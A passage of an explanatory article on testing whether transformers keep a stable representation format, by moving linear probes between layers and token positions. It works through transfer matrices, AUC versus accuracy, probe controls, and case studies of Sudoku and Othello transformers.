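# Testing for a Stable State Format by Moving Probes Between Token Positions and Layers

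## What a probe reads, and what it means for a state to have a format

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in stages to produce an output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to predict some fact about the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the contents of a square on a game board, or the place where a character in a story left an object. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training set, the activations carry information about the fact. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language research back to studies of word vectors from 2015.

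Most probing studies test whether a fact can be read somewhere inside the network. A narrower question is whether the network records the fact in the same way at different places, so that a single probe can read it at all of them without retraining. If so, it makes sense to speak of the network's representation of the board; otherwise, there may be dozens of representations of the same content.

### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

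The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and single moves in a game transcript. At each token position it keeps a vector, a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

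$$x_{l+1}(t) = x_l(t) + F_l\big(x_l(1), \dots, x_l(t)\big)$$

Here $x_l(t)$ is the vector at token position $t$ on its way into layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what layer $l$ computes from that position and the earlier ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. A site is a layer and a token position, which together pick out one vector in the stream.

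We have some reason to expect continuity from layer to layer at one position, because each layer adds to the vector and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. This reasoning doesn't apply between neighbouring positions, because each position starts from its own token. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, supply anything the vector holds about earlier text, and they may write it in a different format from the one it had at the earlier position.

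The equation omits the normalization in real layers, which read a copy of the stream that is rescaled before each computation. Comparisons between sites need vectors of the same kind. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that for one family of language models the usual software option for exporting activations returns the plain stream at every layer except the last, where it returns the normalized version. A probe moved to that layer would be applied to a different quantity without any warning.

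### A state that changes as the text goes on

A state is what is true, at a given point in a sequence, of the world the sequence describes. In the story "The key is in the drawer. Ana moves the key to the shelf. Ana waters the plant," the probe predicts whether the key is on the shelf.

| Text so far ends with | Where the key is | Label for "key on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| "… in the drawer" | drawer | 0 |
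| "… moves the key to the" | drawer, as far as the text has gone | 0 |
| "… to the shelf" | shelf | 1 |
| "… waters the plant" | shelf | 1 |

The true label is defined at every token, but the vector at "plant" may not contain it, so this has to be tested. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models stories about objects that go into, out of and between seven boxes, each ending in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that last token in CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box held each object stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects that the story mentioned (chance was about 0.12). Probes for whether an object was in the box under question reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). The vector held what the question needed and little else. Similarly, a model that reads about Ana's plant may have no trace of the key in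 the vector at "plant", and may still answer a later question correctly by attending back to "shelf".

### The linear probe and its two scores

A linear probe gives each activation vector a score,

$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is a direction learned from examples and $b$ a learned constant. The product $w \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $w$ and ignores everything perpendicular to it. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, who probed a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles, use the common version called logistic regression. It passes $s$ through a squashing function to get a probability between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The probe answers "yes" when $s$ is above zero, so $b$ sets the threshold.

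To train a probe at the last token of the key story, an experimenter would write a few thousand variants, some in which the key ends up on the shelf and some in which it ends up in the drawer. The experimenter would then run the network on all of them, collect the vector at the last token from one layer, and hold back some of the vectors for testing.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. AUC (AUROC in some papers) is the area under the curve that plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. For example, if two drawer stories score −2 and −1, two shelf stories score 1 and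 2, and the threshold is zero, accuracy and AUC are both 1. Adding 3 to every score puts all four stories above zero, so the probe labels them all "shelf" and accuracy falls to 0.5. AUC stays at 1 because every shelf story still scores higher than every drawer story.

### Present, same format, used

People often run three claims together when a probe succeeds, and each needs its own test.

A local probe, which is trained and tested on vectors from the same site, tests whether the information is present at that site. To test whether the information has the same format at two sites, the experimenter trains a probe at one site and applies it at the other without retraining. This is called a frozen probe, and repeating the test for every pair of sites fills a table called the transfer matrix. Testing whether the network uses the information takes an intervention such as activation patching, in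 which the experimenter replaces or edits the activation while the network runs and checks whether the prediction changes.

A network can represent the same fact at two positions without using the same format. Suppose that it records the key's new place by adding the vector (1, 0) at the word "shelf" and (0, 1) at "plant", and adds nothing at either word when the key is in the drawer. A local probe at either word separates the two cases perfectly. But the probe trained at "shelf" reads the first coordinate, so if it is frozen and applied at "plant", it gives every story the same score and its AUC is 0.5. If the network had instead added (−1, 0) at "plant", the frozen probe would rank every moved-key story below every drawer story, for an AUC of 0. Two local probes can therefore be equally accurate while pointing in unrelated directions, so their equal accuracy is not evidence of a shared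 format.

A frozen probe's failure is poor evidence that the state is gone. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports frozen probes that lost much of their accuracy when the experimenters removed only the numbering from the test sentences, but it does not conclude that the representation held nothing recoverable. Even a local probe's failure is inconclusive. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place where the experimenter looked.

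A common format also does not show that the network uses the state. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) at every token from "shelf" onwards, so that one frozen probe reads the key's place throughout. The story then continues "The key is on the", and the network has to supply the next word. It may do this with an attention head that attends directly to the token "shelf" and copies it. In that case, an experimenter can erase or reverse the record at "plant" without changing the answer, because no later computation depends on that record.

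The best-known evidence that a network uses the state a probe reads comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves, and then trained probes to read the board from its activations. They edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions followed the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the unedited predictions were compared with the same altered boards.

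An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes recovered the carry digits of arithmetic problems with similar accuracy across layers and tokens, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions failed to change the carries in the predicted way. The model may still use what the probes found, because a network can, in effect, hold more than one copy of the same information, and an edit may change only one of them. Jiang found such copies in networks trained on simple tracking tasks, such as the nesting depth of brackets. After deleting a probe's direction from a layer's activations, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained, and it recovered the old accuracy. In the bracket-depth transformer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion, and overall it ended within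 0.02 of its starting value in 58 of 60 runs.

Jiang then removed directions one at a time, trying to bring linear probes down to chance. Removing all of these directions reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. So most of a model's accuracy can depend on a representation that looks unused when only one direction is edited. An edit that changes the output as predicted, as with Othello-GPT, is good evidence that the model uses the edited representation, but the failed carry edit leaves open whether the model uses the one it targeted.

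A network can also use a state whose format differs from site to site, provided that its later layers read each version correctly. A frozen probe's success at a new site shows that the state is present there, subject to the controls below.

### Same direction, or same direction and same threshold

A state has a stable format if one fixed readout recovers it at all the sites in question. In the weaker sense, only the direction $w$ has to stay fixed. The frozen probe still ranks shelf stories above drawer stories, but the experimenter has to choose a new $b$ at each site to get the right answers. In the stronger sense, the same $w$ and $b$ work at every site. AUC tests the weaker claim, and accuracy at the original threshold tests the stronger one. The format in the four stories whose scores all rose by 3 is stable only in the weaker sense.

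A probe's direction can transfer to new data even when its threshold does not. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a readout of compliance in a language model between 20 domains of text, which raises the same issue as moving a probe between token positions. The average AUC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, so the direction transferred well. When the threshold was carried over too, average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the bad cases it dropped to 0.556.

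Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an alarm that works unattended at every token needs the threshold to hold. Someone testing whether the network uses one code can usually accept a shift in the probe's scores that is the same for all stories, because such a shift carries no information about the key. Even the stronger sense does not imply that the two sites hold the same vectors. If the code at "plant" were tilted 60 degrees from the code at "shelf", the frozen probe would still pick up half the signal, and with little noise it could still rank every story correctly.

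### What else a good score can mean

The probe may be detecting something other than the state, or it may be computing the state instead of reading it from the activations.

In the key story, the word "shelf" is a correlate of the key's location. At the last token of the second sentence, a probe for "key on the shelf" can score perfectly by detecting that word. Such a probe has learned to identify the current token, so it will fail at "plant" regardless of how the network tracks keys. Adding stories in which Ana moves a cup to the shelf while the key stays put prevents the probe from scoring perfectly this way.

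Mainly complex probes risk computing the answer instead of reading it, but linear probes can do so too. Bracket depth, for example, is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. As Jiang notes, this makes it a linear function of running counts, so a linear probe can do the subtraction on any representation that holds the counts, even if the network never does.

A common control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights, which still preserve a surprising amount of information about the input. On Othello-GPT, a small two-layer network used as a probe had an error rate of 26.2% at the seventh layer of an untrained copy, compared with about 47% for always guessing "empty". The error on the trained network was 1.7%, so Li and colleagues could credit the 24.5-point difference to training.

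The other control randomizes the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%, but on the arbitrary labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The more flexible probe could memorize most of the arbitrary labels, so its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about the network, which is a good part of the case for linear probes.

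When training examples come from more than one token position, a probe can use position as a shortcut. If the key usually reaches the shelf by the twelfth token, the probe can guess "on the shelf" for later tokens and usually be right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the real labels only among activations from the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relation between activations and labels. The paper's probes predicted whether patching in a given hidden state would lead a model to the right answer. They beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

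Frozen probes need these controls as much as local ones do. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the frozen probes that failed without sentence numbers had scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on fresh numbered text, even though they read networks with random weights. The input and the architecture can therefore produce some transfer without any training.

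## The transfer test, worked through on a Sudoku transformer

### Building the matrix

The transfer test comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to know whether a brain holds a memory in one fixed pattern of activity or in a pattern that changes from moment to moment. King and Dehaene (2014) described the method in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* and called it temporal generalization. They train a classifier on recordings of brain activity at one moment and test it at all the others. In a transformer, layers and token positions take the place of moments.

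1. The experimenter chooses the sites. A test across positions fixes a layer and takes the vectors at several tokens. A test across layers fixes a token and takes the vector after each layer. The label has to mean the same thing at every site, for example "the key is on the shelf, as far as the text has gone".
2. The experimenter splits the texts into a training group and a test group and keeps the same split for all sites. Vectors from two positions in one story have much in common besides the state, so a probe that trained on a story at "shelf" may do well on the same story at "plant" for the wrong reason.
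3. At each site, the experimenter trains a linear probe and then freezes its direction $w$ and its constant $b$.
4. Each frozen probe scores the test vectors from every site. The score at site $j$ of the probe from site $i$ goes into row $i$, column $j$ of the transfer matrix, so the local probes' scores lie on the diagonal.
5. The experimenter compares each entry with the diagonal entry in its column.

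The last step gives the transfer gap,

$$G(i,j) = S(j,j) - S(i,j),$$

where $S(i,j)$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$. The comparison runs down a column because all the entries in a column come from the same test vectors. Along a row, a score can fall simply because the state is harder to read at one site than at another, whatever the probe.

King and Dehaene recommend AUC over accuracy because AUC doesn't depend on the frozen threshold. Some software standardizes activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. If it recomputes the mean at the test site, it cancels any shift common to all the scores, and the test can no longer detect a threshold that fails to carry over.

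### What the patterns mean

A simple model shows where the usual patterns come from. Suppose that at each site the vectors for the two states form two round clouds, with noise of size 1 in every direction, and let $\delta_j$ be the vector between the centres of the clouds at site $j$. With enough data, the probe from site $i$ points along $\delta_i$, and its AUC at site $j$ is

$$\text{AUC}(i,j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta_j|\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

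where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The length $|\delta_j|$ measures how clearly the test site separates the two states, and the cosine measures how much of that separation lies along the frozen direction.

In a hypothetical example with four sites, the clouds lie 3 units apart at each site. Sites 1 and 2 use the same direction, site 3 uses a perpendicular one, and site 4 uses the opposite direction to site 1.

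| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Site 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Site 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Site 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

All four local probes score 0.98, so the diagonal doesn't show that the codes differ. Probes score high both within and between sites 1 and 2, which indicates a shared format. Probes moved between site 3 and the other sites do no better than chance, even though every site holds the state.

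A code that changes gradually gives a diagonal band. If the direction turned by 30 degrees at each new position, a frozen probe would score 0.98 at its own position, 0.97 one position later, 0.86 two positions later and 0.50 three positions later. King and Dehaene got such a band when they simulated a chain of brain areas that each became active briefly. They also simulated an area that became inactive and then active again later, which gave high scores at pairs of moments far from the diagonal.

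The scores of 0.02 come from a reversed code and are as informative as scores of 0.98, because changing the sign of $w$ would turn one into the other. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, found a reversal in macaques that had to remember a location on a screen. In one group of prefrontal neurons, the pattern for each location reversed between the cue and the delay that followed, then stayed stable through the delay. A probe for disc colour in Othello-GPT also reverses from one move to the next.

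A matrix can also be asymmetric, with a high score at $(i,j)$ and a low one at $(j,i)$. This happens when one site contains the other's code plus a stronger signal. Suppose the state in the key story adds (3, 0) to the vector at "plant", while at "shelf" the two kinds of story differ by (3, 9) because the second coordinate encodes the word itself. The probe from "plant" uses only the first coordinate and scores 0.98 at both words. The probe from "shelf" relies mostly on the second coordinate, so its score falls from 1.00 at "shelf" to 0.75 at "plant".

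Differences in signal strength make a matrix asymmetric even if the code stays the same. In the formula, a probe's performance depends only on the strength at the test site, so a probe does better when it is trained at a weak site and tested at a strong one than the reverse. King and Dehaene found the opposite when they simulated a slowly growing signal. Their classifiers did better when trained on clean data and tested on noisy data. The direction of an asymmetry therefore doesn't reliably show its cause.

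*Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014) reports a band, a reversal and a block in one experiment. Nine volunteers listened to series of five sounds while 306 sensors recorded the magnetic fields around their heads. The experiment compared series whose fifth sound matched the first four with series whose fifth sound differed, and also compared the usual series in a block of trials with a rare one. Classifiers could detect the odd fifth sound for about 400 milliseconds, but each classifier worked for only about 100, which gave a diagonal band. A classifier trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.707 at that time and 0.343 at 200 milliseconds, a partial reversal. For the rare series, the matrix was close to a solid square that lasted to the end of the recording at 700 milliseconds.

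Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, counted a code as changed between two moments only if the transfer score between them was significantly lower than the local scores at both. By this rule, the code in prefrontal neurons of four macaques remembering where a dot had appeared changed during the cue and shortly after it, then became stable in the delay. The rule guards against mistaking a weak signal for a new code. Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, checked this by adding different amounts of noise to simulated and real brain scans. The matrices of transfer scores became asymmetric, but no region of them met the rule. Similarly, in a transformer, a transfer gap is much better evidence of a changed code if the probe also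 does worse at the new site than where it was trained.

### A network that solves Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow ran the test across layers and token positions. In Sudoku, the player fills a grid of 81 cells so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, every column and each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes. Their transformer has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its residual stream is 576 numbers wide. It receives a puzzle as a list of tokens, each of which places one digit in one cell, followed by a marker that ends the clues. It then adds its own placements to the list until the grid is full.

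The training examples came from a solving program that fills in forced digits first and guesses when it finds none. Special tokens mark where the program starts a guess and where it withdraws one after a contradiction. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, the network completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones. Sudoku suits the transfer test because the board changes with almost every token and the true state is always known.

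Before they could move a probe, they had to find out what the network records. They first trained 81 probes at the end-of-clues marker, each to predict the digit in one cell. These reached only about 80% accuracy. They then trained 729 probes, one for each cell and digit, to predict whether the digit was still a legal candidate for the cell. In layers 4 to 6, these made no errors.

The directions of the candidate probes suggested that the model stored a simpler record. For a given digit, the probes for two cells had an average cosine of about 0.33 if the cells shared just a row, a column or a box, about 0.65 if they shared a box as well as a row or column, and near zero if they shared none of these. These values are close to the 1/3, 2/3 and 0 that would result if each candidate direction were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and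 box.

Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore trained 243 probes, one for each combination of a digit with one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. For example, one probe detects whether there is a 9 in row 3. They trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others. From the middle layers on, the probes made no errors, and unlike the candidate probes, they did not get worse in the last layer.

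A linear probe could score perfectly while doing some of the adding itself, as with bracket depth. Since a digit can appear only once in a row, the value of "there is a 9 in row 3" (1 if true, 0 if false) equals the number of clues so far that put a 9 in row 3. The study doesn't report the control on an untrained network.

### Moving the probes across layers and along the solution

For the matrix across layers, the experimenters trained the 243 probes on the end-of-clues marker at each layer and tested them on the same token at all the other layers. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, but probes from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among those four layers. The experimenters scored transfer by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if a whole group of probes gets its labels right. Scoring well on exact match requires the threshold to carry over as well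 as the direction, so the format across layers 4 to 7 is stable in the stronger sense.

To test transfer across positions, they applied the probes from the end-of-clues marker, unchanged, at each later step of the solution. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up. The probes' AUC stayed at about 1.0 throughout for layers 4 to 7, and dipped to about 0.98 in the middle of the solution for layer 8.

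Part of this contrast comes from the scoring rule, exact match, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the probes for a digit have to be right about all 27 rows, columns and boxes at once. In a figure caption, the match is over a single row, column or box, which would mean nine digits at once. If each probe is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 27 are right in $0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$ of cases, and all nine in $0.95^{9} \approx 0.63$. With 85% accuracy per probe, the figures are about 0.01 and 0.23. Exact match can therefore fall towards zero while each probe is still right most of the time.

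The squared error shows that the decline went further than this, at least in layer 8. It is the average squared difference between a probe's probability and the true label of 0 or 1, so a probe that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, and one that was certain and wrong every time would have an error of 1. The error rose sharply along the solution, most of all in layer 8, where it approached 1.0. By the end, the layer-8 probes were confidently wrong about almost every digit, although their AUC was at least 0.98 throughout.

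### Did the threshold move, or did the scores?

Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the drop in exact match to the probes' threshold. At the end of the clues, many rows, columns and boxes still lack many digits, but near the end of the solution almost all of them contain almost every digit. They argue that this changes the best threshold, while the frozen probes keep the constants they learned on emptier grids. On their account, the network keeps the same record of the board throughout, and only the probes' calibration is wrong.

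Each empty cell leaves one digit missing from its row, one from its column and one from its box. A grid with $e$ empty cells is therefore missing $3e$ of the 243 combinations of a digit with a row, column or box. The share of "present" labels is $1 - e/81$, which equals the share of filled cells. In a puzzle with 27 clues, it rises from one third to nearly one as the grid fills.

But this change can't by itself make a good probe bad. The objection is not in the paper, and it follows from the definition of accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of present labels, $H$ the share of present digits that the probe gets right, and $C$ the share of absent digits that it gets right. Then

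$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)C.$$

Accuracy is a weighted average of $H$ and $C$, so it always lies between them. Changing $p$ changes the weights but not each class's scores. The probes had near-perfect exact match at the end of the clues, where both labels are common, so $H$ and $C$ were both close to 1. If they had stayed there, accuracy would have stayed close to 1 for every value of $p$, and exact match would have stayed high. Exact match fell towards zero, so the scores must have changed.

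An example separates the two effects. Suppose a probe with a threshold of zero gives present digits scores around +2 and absent digits scores around −2, with noise of size 1. Then suppose all the scores fall by 3, so the averages become −1 and −5.

| Situation | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy at the best threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% present, scores unmoved | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
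| 95% present, scores unmoved | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| 50% present, scores moved by 3 | 0.579 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| 95% present, scores moved by 3 | 0.201 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

The second row shows the effect of base rates alone. The best threshold moves to about −0.74, and using it would raise accuracy a little, but the old threshold does no worse than before. In the third row, the shift alone lowers accuracy to about 58%, while the AUC stays at 0.998. The last row combines the two. The probe misses most of the present digits after the shift, and nearly all digits are present as the grid fills, so accuracy drops to 20%. Base rates can thus greatly increase the accuracy lost to a shift, but they don't reduce accuracy on their own.

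The Sudoku probes must have moved in this direction. Near the end of a solution nearly all the labels are "present", so the layer-8 probes could only have a squared error close to 1 if they gave low scores to digits that were on the board.

The paper's data don't show why the scores moved. One possible reason is that all the training vectors came from the end-of-clues marker, while most later vectors come from placement tokens, which add something different to the residual stream. Another is that the network may track how full the grid is along a direction that overlaps with the probes' directions. In either case, the shift must be roughly the same for all boards at a given stage, or small compared with the gap between the classes, because otherwise the AUC would have dropped too.

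A quick follow-up would be to keep each $w$, refit only $b$ at each step of the solution, and see whether exact match recovers. It might not, even if the AUC rounds to 1.0. The probe in the example has an AUC of 0.998 and an accuracy of 0.977 at its best threshold, and 27 such probes would all be right only about 54% of the time.

The paper concludes that the world model is "structurally invariant" throughout the solution. The AUC supports stability only in the weaker sense, because the direction might have turned somewhat. In the two-cloud model, a separation of 9 units would give an AUC of 0.999 even after the code had turned by 60 degrees. Training new probes at late positions would settle this, since the experimenters could measure the angle between the old and new directions.

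### Whether the network uses these directions

To test use, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards at the end-of-clues marker, together with the activations one step later, when the network had placed a digit $d$ in some cell. Let $x_1$ be the vector before the placement, $x_2$ the vector after it, and $\hat w_S$ the direction, scaled to length 1, of the probe for "$d$ is present in $S$". They replaced three components of the earlier vector with those of the later one:

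$$x_1' = x_1 + \sum_{S}\left(\hat w_S\cdot x_2 - \hat w_S\cdot x_1\right)\hat w_S,$$

where $S$ runs over the cell's row, column and box. The edited vector records the digit as already placed, so a network that uses the record should stop proposing it. The logit, which is the raw score the network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, averaged 16.8 for the placement without the edit. After an edit at layer 4 it averaged −7.9. The network's first choice changed in 99.7% of cases, and in 73% of cases the new choice was a legal move on the original board, so the edit had not simply broken the network.

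The edit also includes a small transfer test, because it uses directions learned at the end-of-clues marker to extract a component from a vector one step later. Its success suggests that the directions keep their meaning for at least that step. But the experimenters edited only vectors at the marker, so it's unclear whether the network still uses these directions late in the solution, where exact match collapsed. They also report no edits of the same size along random directions, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop any edit this large would cause.

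Other experiments in the study show which components work with this record. Some attention heads in layers 4 to 6 attend mainly to one box, or to a band of three rows or columns. When the experimenters replaced the output of one of these heads with its average over many puzzles, the logits of illegal placements in its region rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while those in a comparable region fell slightly. The last layer contains 91 neurons that each activate when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell, and raise the logits of all nine placements in that cell by about 3. When the network was about to fill a cell, replacing the output of that cell's neurons with their average lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4. The middle layers therefore appear to collect the constraints, and the last layer appears to turn them into a choice. This may be why the layer-8 probes transferred worst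 along the solution, though the study doesn't test the connection.

### Absent, or written differently?

The paper concludes from the layer matrix that the record of rows, columns and boxes is "absent in early layers" and appears at layer 4. But the transfers would also fail if the early layers stored that record in a different code.

The local scores distinguish these possibilities. If the layer-2 probe were perfect at layer 2 and failed at layer 5, the code would have changed in between. If the probe were already poor at layer 2, there would be no good readout to transfer. The Sudoku results fit the second case better, because the local probes reach near-perfect AUC and near-zero squared error only from layer 4 on. The early rows of the matrix are therefore not evidence of a second code.

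They aren't strong evidence that the state is absent either. A local score below the ceiling could reflect a partial record, which exact match hides. Probes that were each right 85% of the time would score about 0.01 on groups of 27, so they would appear to fail almost completely in the matrix. Scoring the same matrix with AUC would show how much of the early layers' information transfers.

Edits in the early layers also changed the output, which gives another reason for doubt. The layers are numbered 0 to 7 in the patching results and 1 to 8 in the transfer results, but under either numbering the first three rows of the patching results come no later than layer 3. In those rows the logit dropped by an average of 14.0, 8.7 and 15.1, compared with 24.8 at the peak. Something along those early directions affects the answer, but it need not be a record of the board. The vector after the placement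 may also carry the identity of the token just placed, and the edit would copy that too.

### When the local score falls too

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), the frozen probe and the local probe both got worse. The study compared checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at successive stages of training, so its sites share a layer and a token position but differ in training time. Each prompt lists pairs of a name and a task, adds some filler, and asks for the task paired with one of the names. A linear probe reads the answer from the residual stream at the last token.

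During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the accuracy of a frozen probe trained on the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of the local probe, refitted at each checkpoint, fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The final transfer gap is therefore 0.078, about half of the frozen probe's total loss of 0.150.

Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that a fixed probe becomes less compatible with later checkpoints. They don't attribute the refitted probe's loss of 0.072 to information the model lost, or the gap of 0.078 to the model's code rotating. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that a comparison between fitted decoders also depends on the decoders' capacity, their calibration and the sample.

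This restraint is justified. The refitted probe measures what a linear classifier can learn from a limited number of examples, so its score can fall even if no information is gone. The paper also reports a refitted probe that showed no trend over reinforcement learning on code, so the loss of 0.072 may not be robust. A shift in the scores like the one in the Sudoku network would produce a gap without any rotation.

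The effects of rotation and reduced separation aren't additive, even in the simple model of two clouds. With a separation of 3 units, turning the code by 60 degrees lowers the frozen probe's AUC from 0.98 to 0.86, a loss of about 0.13. If the separation has also shrunk to 2 units, the local AUC is 0.92 and the frozen one 0.76, so the same rotation causes a loss of 0.16. The size of a transfer gap therefore doesn't determine the size of the rotation. To find the rotation, an experimenter has to compare the directions, for example by measuring the angle between the class differences at the two checkpoints.

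## Codes that flip or rotate from one position to the next

When a frozen probe fails at a token position where a local probe succeeds, and a shifted threshold doesn't explain the failure, the network records the state along a different direction there. In some networks the direction changes according to a simple rule, and an experimenter who knows the rule can make the frozen probe work again.

### Angle and accuracy

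The earlier model of two clouds gives a probe's accuracy as well as its AUC. Suppose that the network records the two equally common values of a state by adding $+k\,u$ or $-k\,u$ to the activation, where $u$ is a direction of length 1. The noise again has size 1, so $k$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A probe whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ to $u$ receives a signal of $\pm k\cos\theta$ plus noise of size 1. With its threshold at zero, it is wrong only if the noise outweighs the signal and has the opposite sign, so

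$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(k\cos\theta),$$

with $\Phi$ as before. The table gives the results for $k = 2$. Its AUC column comes from the earlier two-cloud formula, with the clouds $2k = 4$ units apart.

| Angle between probe and code | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98% | 0.998 |
| 45° | 92% | 0.977 |
| 60° | 84% | 0.921 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.500 |
| 180° | 2% | 0.002 |

Like AUC, accuracy can stay high after a large change in the code: at 45 degrees the frozen probe loses less than 6 points. An experimenter who has both scores can estimate the angle by turning the formula round:

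$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{frozen accuracy})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{local accuracy})}.$$

A frozen score of 84% against a local score of 98% gives a ratio of about one half, so the angle is about 60 degrees. The estimate is useless when the local probe makes no mistakes, because a perfect score is consistent with any sufficiently large $k$.

A score far below chance is evidence of an orderly code. In a residual stream 512 numbers wide, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.04 with $u$, so with $k = 2$ an unrelated probe would nearly always be right between 43% and 57% of the time. A shifted threshold can't produce a score of 2% either if the two values are equally common, because at worst the probe gives every example the same answer and is right half the time. To score 2%, the probe's direction has to be almost exactly opposite to the code's.

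### The Othello code flips with every move

Othello-GPT has a code of this kind, but the researchers who first probed it missed the pattern. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change discs on the far side of the board, so working out the board state from a list of moves takes some computation.

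Li and colleagues trained the eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named one of the 60 squares that players can fill, and the network received no information about the board, the rules or the colours. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization couldn't explain this, because a network trained without games that began with one particular opening move still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

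They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty, using activations from all the moves of the game together. The best linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network, so training had barely improved the linear readout. Only probes with a hidden layer reached the 1.7% error mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

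In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a neuron that gave reason to doubt that the model encodes discs by fixed colour. The neuron became active on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Its activity depended on which discs belonged to the player about to move, whose colour alternates with each move.

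Nanda then trained two linear probes on the residual stream after layer 6, one on positions where black plays next and the other on positions where white plays next. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions. To get a single direction for colour, Nanda subtracted each probe's "white" direction from its "black" direction, and the two results were nearly negatives of each other. Each probe also worked well on the other player's positions once Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" outputs, though accuracy was lower on the corner squares. A corner disc can never change colour, because it can't lie between two other discs, but it is unclear whether this explains the lower accuracy.

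The pattern is easy to write down. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p_t$ be $+1$ if black plays next after move $t$ and $-1$ if white does. For a given square, the network adds roughly

$$p_t\, c\, u$$

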